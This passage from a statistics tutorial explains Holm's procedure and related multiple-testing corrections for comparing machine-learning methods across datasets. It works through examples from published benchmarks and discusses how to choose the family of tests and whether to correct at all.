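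A paper should therefore give the median difference in the units of the score, with an interval. For paired results the interval needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For the 14 differences in the C4.5 table, the interval from the fourth smallest to the fourth largest is 0 to 0.022. It misses the true median only if three or fewer of the differences fall on one side of the median. Each difference is equally likely to fall on either side, so the probability of this is 2.9% for each side, the same as that of three or fewer heads in 14 coin tosses. The interval therefore has 94% coverage. The interval from the third smallest to the third largest is wider, 0 to 0.033, and has 98.7% coverage.

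The median gain is 0.008, with a 94% interval from 0 to 0.022. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is 0.013, with an interval from 0.003 to about 0.028, but that interval relies on the differences being symmetric. Either estimate is more informative than a label, since a reader can weigh a gain of 0.008 in AUC against the extra work of trying nine values of m. The smallest gain that matters is a judgement to make before seeing the results.

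For independent groups, the matching figure is the median of all the cross-pair differences. In the example with nine training runs, it is 0.55 percentage points, the midpoint of the tenth and eleventh of the 20 sorted differences. From this median and the δ of 0.45, the reader can see how often the new method would win and by roughly how much.

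## Holm's procedure and the error it controls

Most score tables compare more than two methods, so researchers often run many tests, and some can come out significant by luck. Holm's procedure, which Sture Holm published in 1979, limits the chance of any such false positive by comparing all but the largest p-value with thresholds stricter than 0.05.

### How false alarms accumulate

A test at the 0.05 level avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95. If m tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, all of them avoid one with probability 0.95ᵐ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

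1 − 0.95ᵐ.

This is 14% for three tests, 40% for ten, 66% for 21 and 90% for 45.

Tests on the columns of one score table are not independent. The comparisons of method A with B and of A with C both use A's scores, so if A does unusually well by luck, both tests tend to give false alarms. False alarms therefore cluster in fewer experiments. If the methods are equally good and their scores, apart from each dataset's difficulty, are independent and normally distributed, at least one pair in a large score table comes out significant in about 29% of experiments with five methods (ten pairs) and 44% with seven (21 pairs). The formula for independent tests overstates the risk, but the true figure is still far above 5%.

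The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a family, the set of tests that a researcher corrects together. A procedure controls this rate at 0.05 if the probability is at most 5% whichever null hypotheses are true. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes this strong control from weak control, which guarantees the limit only when every null hypothesis is true. A common shortcut is to run a single overall test of whether the methods differ and, if it is significant, to test every pair at 0.05. This gives only weak control. If one of seven methods is far worse than the rest, the overall test will almost always be significant. If the other six are equally good, the tests among them will then produce at least one false rejection in about 37% of experiments.

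If none of the methods differ, up to 5% of experiments still produce a rejection, and all of those rejections are false. Even strong control therefore does not guarantee that a given list of rejections has a 95% chance of being entirely correct.

### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's correction rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most α/m. For 21 tests at the 0.05 level, the threshold is 0.0024.

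To see why this works, suppose that N of the m null hypotheses are true. Each of them has a p-value of α/m or less with probability at most α/m. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. The family-wise error rate is therefore at most

N × α/m ≤ α.

The bound depends on N, the number of true null hypotheses. If only seven of 21 are true, the correction keeps the rate to at most 1.7%, well below the 5% the researcher was willing to accept. Being stricter than necessary reduces power, and Holm's procedure recovers some of the lost power.

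### Holm's algorithm

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise, reject its null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with α/(m − 1), the one after that with α/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Retain that null hypothesis and all those after it, even if a later p-value is below its own threshold.

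Holm's thresholds rise from α/m for the smallest p-value to α for the largest. *MARS* (Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek, 2026) gives the correct formula, α/(m − i + 1) for the i-th smallest p-value, but wrongly describes the thresholds as becoming stricter. Demšar writes α/(k − i), which is the same formula when one of k methods is the control, because m = k − 1.

In his example, Demšar extends the C4.5 comparison by tuning the minimum leaf size, m, and a confidence level, cf, that affects how much of the tree the program prunes. He compared three tuned versions with the untuned one on the same 14 datasets. The p-values come from the versions' average ranks, so the p-value for tuning m alone differs from the Wilcoxon result of 0.0073.

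| Tuned settings | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and cf | 0.016 | 0.0167 | 0.0167 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| m only | 0.019 | 0.0167 | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| cf only | 0.607 | 0.0167 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.607 |

Holm's procedure rejects the first two null hypotheses, while Bonferroni's correction rejects only the first. If the family had contained a fourth test, the first threshold would have been 0.0125 and Holm's procedure would have rejected nothing.

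An adjusted p-value is the smallest significance level at which a procedure would reject a null hypothesis. For Bonferroni's correction, it is m times the p-value. For Holm's procedure, it is the i-th smallest p-value times m − i + 1, or the previous adjusted value if that is larger. Both are capped at 1. For tuning m alone, this gives 0.019 × 2 = 0.038, which rises to 0.048 because the procedure cannot reject the second hypothesis without rejecting the first. Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value has no meaning of its own because it depends on the other tests in the family, and that researchers must still fix α before they see the data.

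The proof that Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate uses the union bound again. Suppose that N of the m null hypotheses are true. The probability that at least one of their p-values is α/N or less is at most N × α/N = α. So with probability at least 1 − α, all N of these p-values are above α/N. In that case, when the procedure reaches its first true null hypothesis, it has rejected only false ones. There are m − N false ones, so at least N hypotheses remain, including this one, and its threshold is at most α/N. Its p-value is above α/N, so the procedure stops there without rejecting any true null hypothesis.

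Since no threshold is below α/m, Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni's correction rejects, but it does not always reject more. Hemerik tests which of 279 characteristics of a house are related to its sale price, and Bonferroni's correction rejects 36 null hypotheses. Holm's procedure raises the threshold from 0.00018 to 0.00021, but the next p-value is 0.00024, so it stops at 36 too. The gain over Bonferroni's correction is largest when many of the differences are real and easy to detect.

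A Bonferroni-type correction comes with matching confidence intervals, and Holm's procedure has no equally simple ones. With 21 comparisons, a researcher can calculate a 99.76% interval for each difference, and all 21 will contain their true values with probability at least 95%. Demšar thought the only advantage of a Bonferroni-type correction was that it is easier to describe and draw, but these intervals are another.

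### Whether the tests must be independent

Both proofs above need only that each p-value is valid on its own. They don't need independence because they never multiply probabilities together. Demšar makes a common mistake when he calls Bonferroni's correction weak because it "supposes the independence of the hypotheses", a remark he credits to a 1997 paper by the computer scientist Steven Salzberg. The confusion may come from the formula 1 − 0.95ᵐ, which does assume independence and which textbooks often use to introduce the correction.

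Both procedures lose power when the tests are strongly and positively related. With 21 copies of the same test, Bonferroni's correction has a family-wise error rate of 0.24% instead of 5%. *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures* (2022) shows that, for correlated normal test statistics, the error rate of Holm's procedure approaches zero as the number of tests grows. The loss is much smaller in an ordinary score table. For the seven equally good methods above, Bonferroni's correction has a family-wise error rate of about 3.8%.

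Under some other kinds of dependence, the familywise error rate with Bonferroni's correction can reach α. For example, if no two false positives can occur in the same experiment, their probabilities add up exactly. A procedure that controls this rate under every kind of dependence therefore cannot start with a threshold above α/m for all the tests.

Zbyněk Šidák's correction of 1967 does depend on how the tests are related. It uses the threshold at which m independent tests have a family-wise error rate of exactly α:

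1 − (1 − α)^(1/m).

The Šidák threshold for m tests is 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). At α = 0.05, it is 0.00244 for 21 tests, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00238, and it is never more than 2.6% higher than Bonferroni's for any number of tests. The Holm–Šidák procedure applies the same formula at each step i of Holm's algorithm, with m − i + 1 in place of m.

Papers describe the assumptions of Šidák's correction differently. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) states that it requires independence. *False Discovery Rate Computation* (2020) describes it as exact for independent tests, conservative under positive dependence and too lenient under negative dependence. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) notes that Šidák's own inequality covers normally distributed test statistics. These statements are compatible. A two-sided p-value depends only on the absolute size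 of the test statistic, and for jointly normal statistics the inequality holds whatever their correlations, including negative ones. The correction is too lenient only when one false positive makes others less likely, and even then the family-wise error rate cannot exceed 5.13% at the 0.05 level.

*Beyond IID* names the Holm–Šidák correction but justifies it by saying that Holm's procedure does not assume independent tests, which is true only of the plain Holm procedure. This probably made little difference to its results, since two-sided Wilcoxon tests on 142 datasets have nearly normal test statistics. But the two versions can disagree about a p-value close to the threshold, so a paper should name the one it used.

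### Procedures that reject more

*An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) compares five learning programs (C4.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier, naive Bayes, a kernel method and the rule learner CN2) on 30 datasets. Comparing each pair of programs gives ten p-values. Two were below one in a million, and the others were 0.0029, 0.0048, 0.008, 0.0101, 0.0128, 0.0247, 0.744 and 0.8065. The table shows how many of the ten null hypotheses each procedure rejects at the 0.05 level.

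| Procedure | Assumption about how the tests are related | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | None | 4 |
| Holm | None | 5 |
| Hochberg | Independence or certain kinds of positive dependence | 5 |
| Holm–Šidák | Independence, certain kinds of positive dependence, or two-sided tests with normal statistics | 6 |
| Shaffer (static) | Any dependence, but the null hypotheses must be logically linked | 6 |
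| Hommel | As for Hochberg | 7 |
| Bergmann–Hommel | As for Shaffer | 8 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | As for Hochberg; controls only the false discovery rate | 8 |
| No correction | – | 8 |

García and Herrera report the counts for Holm, Shaffer, Bergmann–Hommel and Bonferroni (which they call the Nemenyi procedure), and the other counts follow from the same p-values. The sixth p-value, 0.0101, is just above Holm's threshold of 0.0100 and just below the Holm–Šidák threshold of 0.0102.

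Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts with the largest p-value. It compares that p-value with α, the next largest with α/2, and so on until one is at or below its threshold. It then rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. With two tests, α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm's procedure rejects neither null hypothesis because 0.03 is above 0.025, but Hochberg's rejects both because 0.04 is below 0.05.

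Hommel's procedure is easiest to understand through closed testing, a general method for controlling the family-wise error rate. For every possible group of null hypotheses, closed testing tests the claim that all members of the group are true. It rejects an individual hypothesis only if it rejects every group that contains it. The true null hypotheses make up one of these groups, and the probability of wrongly rejecting that group is at most α. Closed testing can reject a true null hypothesis only when this happens, so the family-wise error rate is also at most α.

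Using Bonferroni's test for each group, which rejects when the group's smallest p-value is at most α divided by the group's size, gives the same result as Holm's procedure. Hommel's procedure instead uses a test by R. J. Simes. For a group of size s, this test rejects if the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/s for at least one i, so several moderately small p-values can together lead to a rejection. Simes' test can fail under some kinds of dependence, but Hemerik notes that such cases are quite hard to find. Demšar found little practical difference between these procedures and Holm's, as did García and Herrera. In García and Herrera's example, however, Hommel's procedure rejects two more null hypotheses than Holm's.

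**Logical links between pairs.** If methods A and B perform equally well, and so do B and C, then A and C must also perform equally well. With three methods, it is therefore impossible for exactly two of the three null hypotheses to be true. With five methods, the number of true null hypotheses can only be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 10. If one of the ten is false, at most six of the other nine can be true. After the first rejection, Juliet Shaffer's static procedure therefore compares the second-smallest p-value with α/6, instead of the α/9 in Holm's procedure. For four methods, such as the four ways of training networks that Schnurr and colleagues compared using Holm's correction, the second threshold would be α/3 instead of α/5.

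The Bergmann–Hommel procedure also uses the fact that some null hypotheses cannot be true together. In the example above, the last three p-values belong to naive Bayes against CN2 (0.0247), nearest neighbour against CN2 (0.744) and C4.5 against naive Bayes (0.8065). Holm's procedure allows for all three null hypotheses being true, so it would compare 0.0247 with a threshold of 0.0167. But if they were all true, C4.5 and nearest neighbour would also perform equally well, and that comparison has a p-value of 0.0048. Bergmann–Hommel rules out such combinations and rejects the null hypothesis for naive Bayes and CN2.

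The drawback of the Bergmann–Hommel procedure is computing time, because it has to check every combination of hypotheses that could be true together. There are 51 such combinations for five methods, 21,146 for nine and about 5 × 10²⁰ for 27. García and Herrera also repeated Demšar's sampling experiment, drawing ten datasets at a time from a pool of 50. Bergmann–Hommel rejected the most hypotheses, followed by Shaffer's procedure. They recommend Holm's procedure when there are many datasets relative to the number of methods, strongly encourage Shaffer's because it is only slightly harder, and reserve Bergmann–Hommel for small differences. Like Demšar, they counted rejections without establishing which were correct.

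The logical argument applies to García and Herrera's tests, which compare average ranks, but it can fail for pairwise Wilcoxon tests. Suppose three kinds of dataset are equally common, and on them A's lead over B is 1, −1 and 0 points, while B's lead over C is 1, 0 and −1 points. Both sets of differences are symmetric around zero, so both Wilcoxon null hypotheses are true. But A's lead over C is 2, −1 and −1 points, which is not symmetric around zero, so the third null hypothesis is false. Holm's procedure is the safer choice with Wilcoxon tests because it does not assume that the truth of some null hypotheses implies the truth of others.

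**Permutation methods.** Holm's procedure has to allow for the worst kind of dependence because it uses only the p-values. The maxT method, which Westfall and Young introduced in 1993, estimates the dependence from the data. For paired differences, one version works as follows:

1. Calculate a test statistic for every comparison, such as the absolute difference between the rank sums of gains and losses.
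2. Choose datasets at random and reverse the signs of all the differences on each chosen dataset together. Recalculate every statistic and record the largest.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The threshold is the value that the largest statistic exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions.
4. Reject every null hypothesis whose original statistic is above the threshold. Remove those comparisons and repeat until there are no new rejections.

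Since each reversal affects a whole row, the recalculated statistics keep the correlations of the original ones. The correction therefore treats two nearly identical methods almost as one. Demšar's three comparisons all involve untuned C4.5, so their test statistics have a correlation of 0.5 under the null hypothesis. Accounting for this correlation raises the threshold for the smallest p-value from 0.0167 to about 0.0188. The threshold rises further when the tests are more strongly correlated. This version needs a stronger assumption than separate Wilcoxon tests do. For the true null hypotheses, the whole set of differences on a dataset must be as likely to occur with all its signs reversed.

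The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of rejections that are false. For m tests at level α, it finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and rejects that null hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values. Hemerik illustrates stepwise procedures with the p-values 0.007, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.185. At the 0.05 level, Holm's procedure rejects one of these null hypotheses and Benjamini–Hochberg rejects three, because 0.030 is below 3 × 0.05/4 = 0.0375. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* notes that the guarantee can hold under any dependence among the p-values if the researcher divides the level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 36 tests that sum is about 4.2, so much of the extra power over Holm's procedure is lost.

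*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks for language models, applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs of nine models, with 156 to 160 tasks per pair. After the correction, 34 of the differences remained significant. The other two were between models with adjacent ranks. Muse Spark 1.1 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.2 percentage points (interval −2.9 to 5.1), and GLM-5.2 led Grok 4.5 by 1.9 points (−1.6 to 5.4).

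This kind of ranking shows the weakness of the false discovery rate for comparing methods. The 28 pairs that were two or more ranks apart were easy to separate, and each easy rejection raises the threshold for the close ones. With 34 rejections the threshold reaches 0.047, barely below the uncorrected 0.05. On average, up to 5% of the 34 rejections, or 1.7, could be false, and these would probably be among the close pairs that readers care most about. Three other pairs with adjacent ranks were significant only by a small margin, with adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Holm's thresholds for the 32nd, 33rd and 34th p-values would have been 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so some of these three might not have been significant under his procedure.

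One reason to prefer the family-wise error rate to the false discovery rate for comparing learning programs is that, when the latter is controlled, easy comparisons can make false positives more likely among close ones. Demšar's reason was that researchers must decide what false discovery rate is acceptable. This is a weaker reason, since they must also choose a level for the family-wise error rate.

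### How many datasets a rejection needs

The smallest two-sided p-value of the exact Wilcoxon test on N datasets is 2/2ᴺ, and Holm's procedure rejects nothing unless the smallest p-value is at most α/m. Any rejection therefore requires

2/2ᴺ ≤ α/m.

The table gives the smallest N that satisfies this at the 0.05 level when a researcher tests every pair of methods.

| Methods | Pairs tested | First Holm threshold | Fewest datasets | Fewest with one loss, by the smallest margin |
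|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.0011 | 11 | 12 |
| 27 | 351 | 0.00014 | 14 | 15 |

These minimums apply when one method beats another on every dataset, or on all but one. Less one-sided results need many more datasets. If the C4.5 table's exact Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0073 were the smallest in its family, it would remain significant after Holm's correction only if the family had at most six tests, which is the number of pairs among four methods.

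*From Intent to Improvement* (2026) tests an AI agent that searches for datasets to train other models on. It compares the agent with four alternatives across nine combinations of subject area and base model, using a permutation test that tries all 512 sign patterns. The p-values are 0.0039, 0.0039, 0.0078 and 0.0195. The first two are the smallest possible with nine combinations, so the agent beat those two alternatives on all nine. All four comparisons remain significant at the 0.05 level after Holm's correction, with adjusted p-values of 0.0156 for the first three and 0.0195 for the last. With more than 12 comparisons in the family, even a win on all nine combinations would not have been significant after correction.

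The paper lists weaknesses in its evidence, including that each system ran only once, and notes that Holm correction repairs none of them. The nine units may also not be independent, because some share a subject area or a base model. Holm's procedure remains valid when the tests depend on each other, but it doesn't correct for dependence between the units within a test, which makes the p-values too small.

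The minimums in the table apply only to corrections that use the p-values alone. If one method in every pair wins on all six datasets, the maxT method can reject every null hypothesis, however many methods there are. Only two of the 64 joint sign patterns give a largest statistic as extreme as the observed one, so the adjusted p-value is 0.031.

*Beyond IID* used 142 datasets, far more than the minimum, and 260 of its 351 pairs of model versions remained significantly different after correction (74.1%, though the paper prints 74.6%). The 27 versions were all 11 models with default settings, eight of them also with tuned settings, and the same eight with tuned models combined into an ensemble. The researchers scored each version from 0 for the best on a dataset to 1 for the worst, which put different metrics on a common scale.

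Many of the 260 were probably never in doubt, because the versions range from an untuned linear model, rated 792 on the Elo scale that also ranks chess players, to an ensemble of tuned neural networks, rated 1283. The count shows that most pairs can be told apart, but it doesn't show whether the leading versions can be told apart from each other.

The result also shows how much correction raises the effect size needed for significance when there are many datasets. Bonferroni's correction would have required a p-value of at most 0.00014 for every pair, but Holm's threshold had risen to 0.00054 by the 260th rejection. A pair of versions needed a matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation of about 0.19 to be significant in an uncorrected test at the 0.05 level, 0.33 at Holm's 260th step and 0.37 with Bonferroni's correction.

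## Which comparisons to correct together

Holm's procedure limits false rejections within a family of tests, but the researcher chooses the family, and that choice can change which differences are significant. Suppose a paper compares a new method with four older ones, and the smallest of the four p-values is 0.012. If the family contains only these four tests, the first threshold is 0.05/4, or 0.0125, and the difference is significant. If the family contains all ten pairs of the five methods, and no other pair has a smaller p-value, the first threshold is 0.05/10, or 0.005, and the same difference is not significant.

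### What changes when the family grows

Suppose the researcher adds a fifth baseline to the family of four tests. If the new method beats it easily, with a p-value of 0.0001, Holm's procedure rejects that null hypothesis first and then compares 0.012 with 0.05/4, as before. If the new method performs about as well as the fifth baseline, with a p-value of 0.6, Holm's procedure compares 0.012 with 0.05/5, or 0.01, and does not reject. Under Bonferroni's correction, the threshold would be 0.01 in both cases, so 0.012 would not be significant.

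Under Holm's procedure, adding a weak baseline has little effect on the other comparisons, provided that there are enough datasets. On eight datasets, the exact Wilcoxon test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0078. If a method beats each of six baselines on all eight datasets, all six results are significant, because Holm's first threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083. Adding a seventh baseline that also loses on all eight lowers the first threshold to 0.0071, and none of the seven results is significant.

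Splitting a table into separate families makes it easier to reject a hypothesis. Suppose that a researcher compares all ten pairs of five methods on accuracy and again on training time, and that the smallest p-value is 0.004. It fails in one family of 20 tests, where the threshold is 0.0025, but passes if each measure has its own table and family of ten, where the threshold is 0.005. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the chance of a false rejection is at most 5% in each table and can therefore reach 10% over both.

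### The case against correcting

Some researchers think nobody should correct. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argued that fewer false rejections always mean more missed differences. He also objected that routine correction assumes a "universal null hypothesis", in which chance is the first explanation for everything observed, whereas empirical science expects to find regularities. His view was influential because he was the first editor of the journal *Epidemiology* and, according to *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020), is among the most cited people in that field. Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that correction makes the interpretation of one finding depend on how many other tests someone ran. Perneger thought it generally best for researchers to describe which tests they ran and why.

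Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answers each of these arguments. Perneger claimed that a significant result after Bonferroni's correction shows that two groups differ but not where. Frane points out that this is true of a single overall test but not of separate corrected tests. Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures limit false rejections whichever null hypotheses are true, so each rejection can be interpreted separately.

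Frane replies that the concern about missed differences would justify any significance level, however lax, and that the proper remedy is a larger sample. He found nine medical papers that defended uncorrected tests with an identical sentence citing Rothman. Critics also say that the choice of family is arbitrary, since a family could just as well include every test of a researcher's career. Frane calls the choice "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of a sample size.

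Rothman's argument is stronger in machine learning than Frane's reply suggests, because two different learning programs hardly ever perform exactly equally well. If every null hypothesis is false, no rejection can be false in the strict sense, but the worse program can still come out significantly better. When the true difference is close to zero, this happens in about 2.5% of two-sided tests at the 0.05 level. With ten such tests, if independent, it would happen at least once in about 22% of experiments.

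Perneger is also right that adding a baseline changes nothing about the two methods already in the table. A p-value of 0.012 is the same evidence in a family of four comparisons as in a family of ten, but the 5% limit has to cover more comparisons in the larger family.

### Every baseline, some baseline, this baseline

Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that the need for correction depends on the claim. In this view, only disjunction testing, where one significant result is enough to support the claim, needs a correction. Conjunction testing, where every result must be significant, and individual testing, where each result supports only its own claim, do not.

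Suppose a new method is ahead of baselines A, B, C and D, with p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.045. Holm's procedure rejects the null hypotheses for A and B, then stops at C because 0.030 is above C's threshold of 0.025.

| Claim | Holm on all four tests | No correction | Rubin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It beats every baseline | Not supported | Supported | Supported, since the largest p-value is below 0.05 |
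| It beats some baseline | Supported | Supported | Supported, since the smallest p-value is below 0.0125 |
| It beats baseline C | Not supported | Supported | Supported, since 0.030 is below 0.05 |

**"Our method beats every baseline."** This claim needs no correction. If it is false, the method fails to beat at least one baseline. The researcher makes the claim only if the test against that baseline is also significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. Frane agrees that there is no inflation to correct when a claim requires every test to be significant. However, this requirement lowers power. If the researcher has an 80% chance of detecting each of four differences and the tests are independent, they would detect all four only 41% of the time.

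The data can support the claim that a method beats every baseline even when Holm's procedure does not support the claim that it beats baseline C. This is because the first claim is all or nothing: a researcher who relies on it cannot claim a win over A alone if the comparison with D is not significant. A researcher who would fall back on Holm's procedure in that case is using part of Hochberg's procedure and has to accept its assumptions about how the tests are related.

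**"Our method beats some baseline."** All sides except Rothman's and Perneger's would correct here. With four independent tests and no real differences, at least one would be significant 19% of the time. Few papers make this claim explicitly, because beating the weakest baseline would be enough to support it. More often, papers claim that some variant of the new method beats the baseline. A researcher who tries five useless variants in independent tests and reports any that wins will report a false win 23% of the time.

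**"Our method beats this baseline."** Rubin argues that a test of one hypothesis keeps its 5% error rate even if the researcher runs a million others alongside it. In his example, an experiment on study habits tested whether alternating between topics affected students' predictions of their learning (p = 0.003) and their actual learning (p = 0.048). The researchers drew a separate conclusion about each outcome, but they had lowered the threshold to 0.025 for two tests, so they reported no significant effect on actual learning. García-Pérez reviewed 109 psychology articles that used corrections, and all of them likewise interpreted each test individually.

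Rubin is right about the error rate of a test that the researcher would have reported whatever its result. But results are rarely reported that way. If an abstract mentions baseline C because that comparison was significant, the claim is in effect that the method beats at least one of the baselines. Rubin's stricter point, that corrected tests support only a joint claim, is wrong for the same reason as Perneger's.

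The remaining disagreement is about whether it matters more to avoid an error in one particular comparison or to avoid any error in the list of significant ones. The second usually matters more for a ranking of methods, because readers look up whichever pair interests them.

A researcher can avoid much of the dispute by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the new method against the strongest baseline. MPOG (2025), a hospital network that studies surgery and anaesthesia, gives similar advice on medical studies with several outcomes. The researcher can then test the other comparisons in a fixed order, each at the full 0.05 level, stopping at the first that is not significant. The order must not depend on the results. The family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% because any false rejection requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the list, which happens at most 5% of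 the time.

### Shrinking the estimates instead

Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima argued in 2012 that researchers should usually replace correction with a multilevel model. For a score table, this model treats the methods' true average scores as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation, τ, from the data. It then pulls the observed averages towards their common mean, more strongly when they are noisier.

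If each average has a standard error of s, the model multiplies the gap between two methods by τ²/(τ² + s²) and the gap's standard error by the square root of that fraction. A gap with a z-score of z before the adjustment therefore has a z-score of

z × √[τ²/(τ² + s²)]

after it, if we treat τ as known. When τ equals s, a gap needs an original z-score of 2.77, or an uncorrected p-value of 0.0056, before its 95% interval excludes zero. When τ is twice s, it needs 2.19, or a p-value of 0.028. The number of comparisons does not appear in the formula. The same fitted model also covers all three claims about baselines, because the researcher can simulate scores from it and count how often the new method leads every baseline, some baseline or a particular one.

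The researcher still has to choose a family, which here is the set of methods that share the distribution. A few very weak baselines widen the spread and raise τ, so the model shrinks the estimates less and the gaps between the good methods become easier to declare real. With only five methods, the data provide little information about τ, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

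### Better on k of n datasets

Many papers test two methods separately on each dataset, using the test items as units, and report that the new one is significantly better on, say, eight of 12. The tests on all 12 datasets then form the family to correct together. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes counting the datasets on which one method is better from identifying them, and recommends Holm's procedure for identifying them.

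For the first they use a partial-conjunction test, whose null hypothesis is that the method is better on fewer than u of the N datasets. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and write p₍ᵤ₎ for the u-th. To reject this null hypothesis, the evidence must remain strong even without the u − 1 most favourable datasets. One version applies Bonferroni's correction to the remaining p-values:

(N − u + 1) × p₍ᵤ₎.

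The other test uses Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p over the remaining p-values and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2(N − u + 1) degrees of freedom. The researcher starts at u = 1 and increases u until the combined p-value is above 0.05. The last u with a combined p-value of 0.05 or less is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the number of datasets where the methods differ.

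Dror and colleagues applied this to Mate and Redshift, two programs that find the grammatical structure of sentences. Mate scored higher on all seven genres of English text, by 0.36 to 1.02 percentage points. The table shows their p-values and the two combined p-values for each u.

| u | Genre | p-value | Bonferroni version | Fisher version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News magazines | 0.0046 | 0.032 | 0.0003 |
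| 2 | Newswire | 0.0376 | 0.226 | 0.004 |
| 3 | Web text | 0.0823 | 0.412 | 0.012 |
| 4 | Telephone conversations | 0.0912 | 0.365 | 0.024 |
| 5 | Pivot text | 0.0969 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| 6 | Broadcast conversations | 0.0979 | 0.196 | 0.083 |
| 7 | Broadcast news | 0.1662 | 0.166 | 0.166 |

Two p-values are below 0.05, so the usual count would be two genres. The Bonferroni version supports only one, which Holm's procedure identifies as news magazines. Five more p-values are just under or somewhat above 0.1, which would be an unlikely coincidence if Mate were no better on most of those genres. The Fisher version therefore supports at least five genres, but it cannot show which ones.

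Fisher's method requires independent datasets. In a simulation with 100 datasets, no real differences and correlated results on 66 of the datasets, it falsely found at least one difference in 23% of runs, compared with 4.6% for the Bonferroni version and 94% for the usual count. Dror and colleagues therefore recommend the Bonferroni version when datasets overlap. In one comparison of 12 setups that shared test data, the Bonferroni version lowered the count of wins from ten to six.

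The method also needs one-sided p-values, which are small only when the named method is ahead. Another of their examples compares two programs that label words by part of speech in 23 languages. The Fisher version counts 16 languages on which the first program, MIMICK, is supposedly better, but MIMICK scored higher on only 13. Holm's list of six such languages includes Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, where MIMICK scored lower. Two-sided p-values would explain both errors, since they are small for large losses as well as large wins.

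A Wilcoxon test across datasets checks whether one method tends to do better over all of them, although Dror and colleagues describe Demšar's approach as testing whether it is better on at least one. In the comparison of Mate and Redshift, one method wins on all seven genres, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016. This supports a claim about genres like these, but it doesn't establish how many of the individual genres have a real difference.

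### Three families from 2026

Recent papers that use Holm's procedure draw the family in quite different places.

| Paper | Family | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ayyad and colleagues | All pairs of methods on the same dataset and subset size | A separate 5% limit for each of 12 combinations |
| *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* | 62 combinations of file formats against the best single format, for each metric | First threshold of 0.0008 |
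| Novaes and colleagues | The 15 pairs of six classifiers, for each dataset and metric | First threshold of 0.0033 |

The choice of which comparisons to correct together made little difference to Ayyad and colleagues' clearest results. When a method wins on all 1,000 test suites, the p-value is so small that it would remain significant whichever comparisons were grouped with it.

In the URL study, many of the comparisons in the family were almost certain to be significant. A combination pools the web addresses found in each of its formats, so one that includes the baseline format can never find fewer addresses than the baseline alone. For the main metric, 31 of the 62 combinations included the baseline, and all 31 were significantly better than it. Rejecting their null hypotheses raises Holm's threshold for the other 31 to at least 0.0016, twice its starting value. Under Bonferroni's correction,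 including these near-certain results would have made it harder for the other comparisons to reach significance without adding information.

Novaes and colleagues found 31 significant differences in F1-score, a measure that combines precision and recall, among 105 pairwise comparisons across seven datasets. They treated the 15 comparisons on each dataset as one family. Each test used ten random splits, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.00195. That is below Holm's first threshold for a family of 15 (0.00333) but above the one for a family of 30 (0.00167). Merging two datasets into one family would therefore have removed every significant result on both, and a single family for all seven datasets would have left none.

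Correcting each dataset's comparisons separately is reasonable if each dataset supports its own conclusion. But Novaes and colleagues also add the wins across datasets, reporting for example that the largest classifier won ten comparisons and lost none. If the individual tests were valid, which the overlapping splits make doubtful, an average of up to 0.55 datasets out of 11 would contain a false rejection. The total is still informative, but Holm's 5% limit on the chance of any false rejection does not apply to it.

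### Comparisons that never reach the table

The corrections described so far count only the tests that the researcher included. Suppose that someone tries 20 variants of a method, none of them better than the baseline, and reports only the best. If the tests are independent, at least one variant will be significantly different from the baseline 64% of the time. The published table may compare that variant with four baselines and use Holm's procedure to correct for four tests, although the search covered 80. Frane warns that if nobody planned the tests, their number may be impossible to determine, and correcting only the ones formally run gives a false sense of security.

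Selecting the best variant also inflates its score. If k equally good variants have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error, the highest observed score will exceed their shared true score by an average of about 1.03 standard errors when k is four and 1.87 when k is 20.

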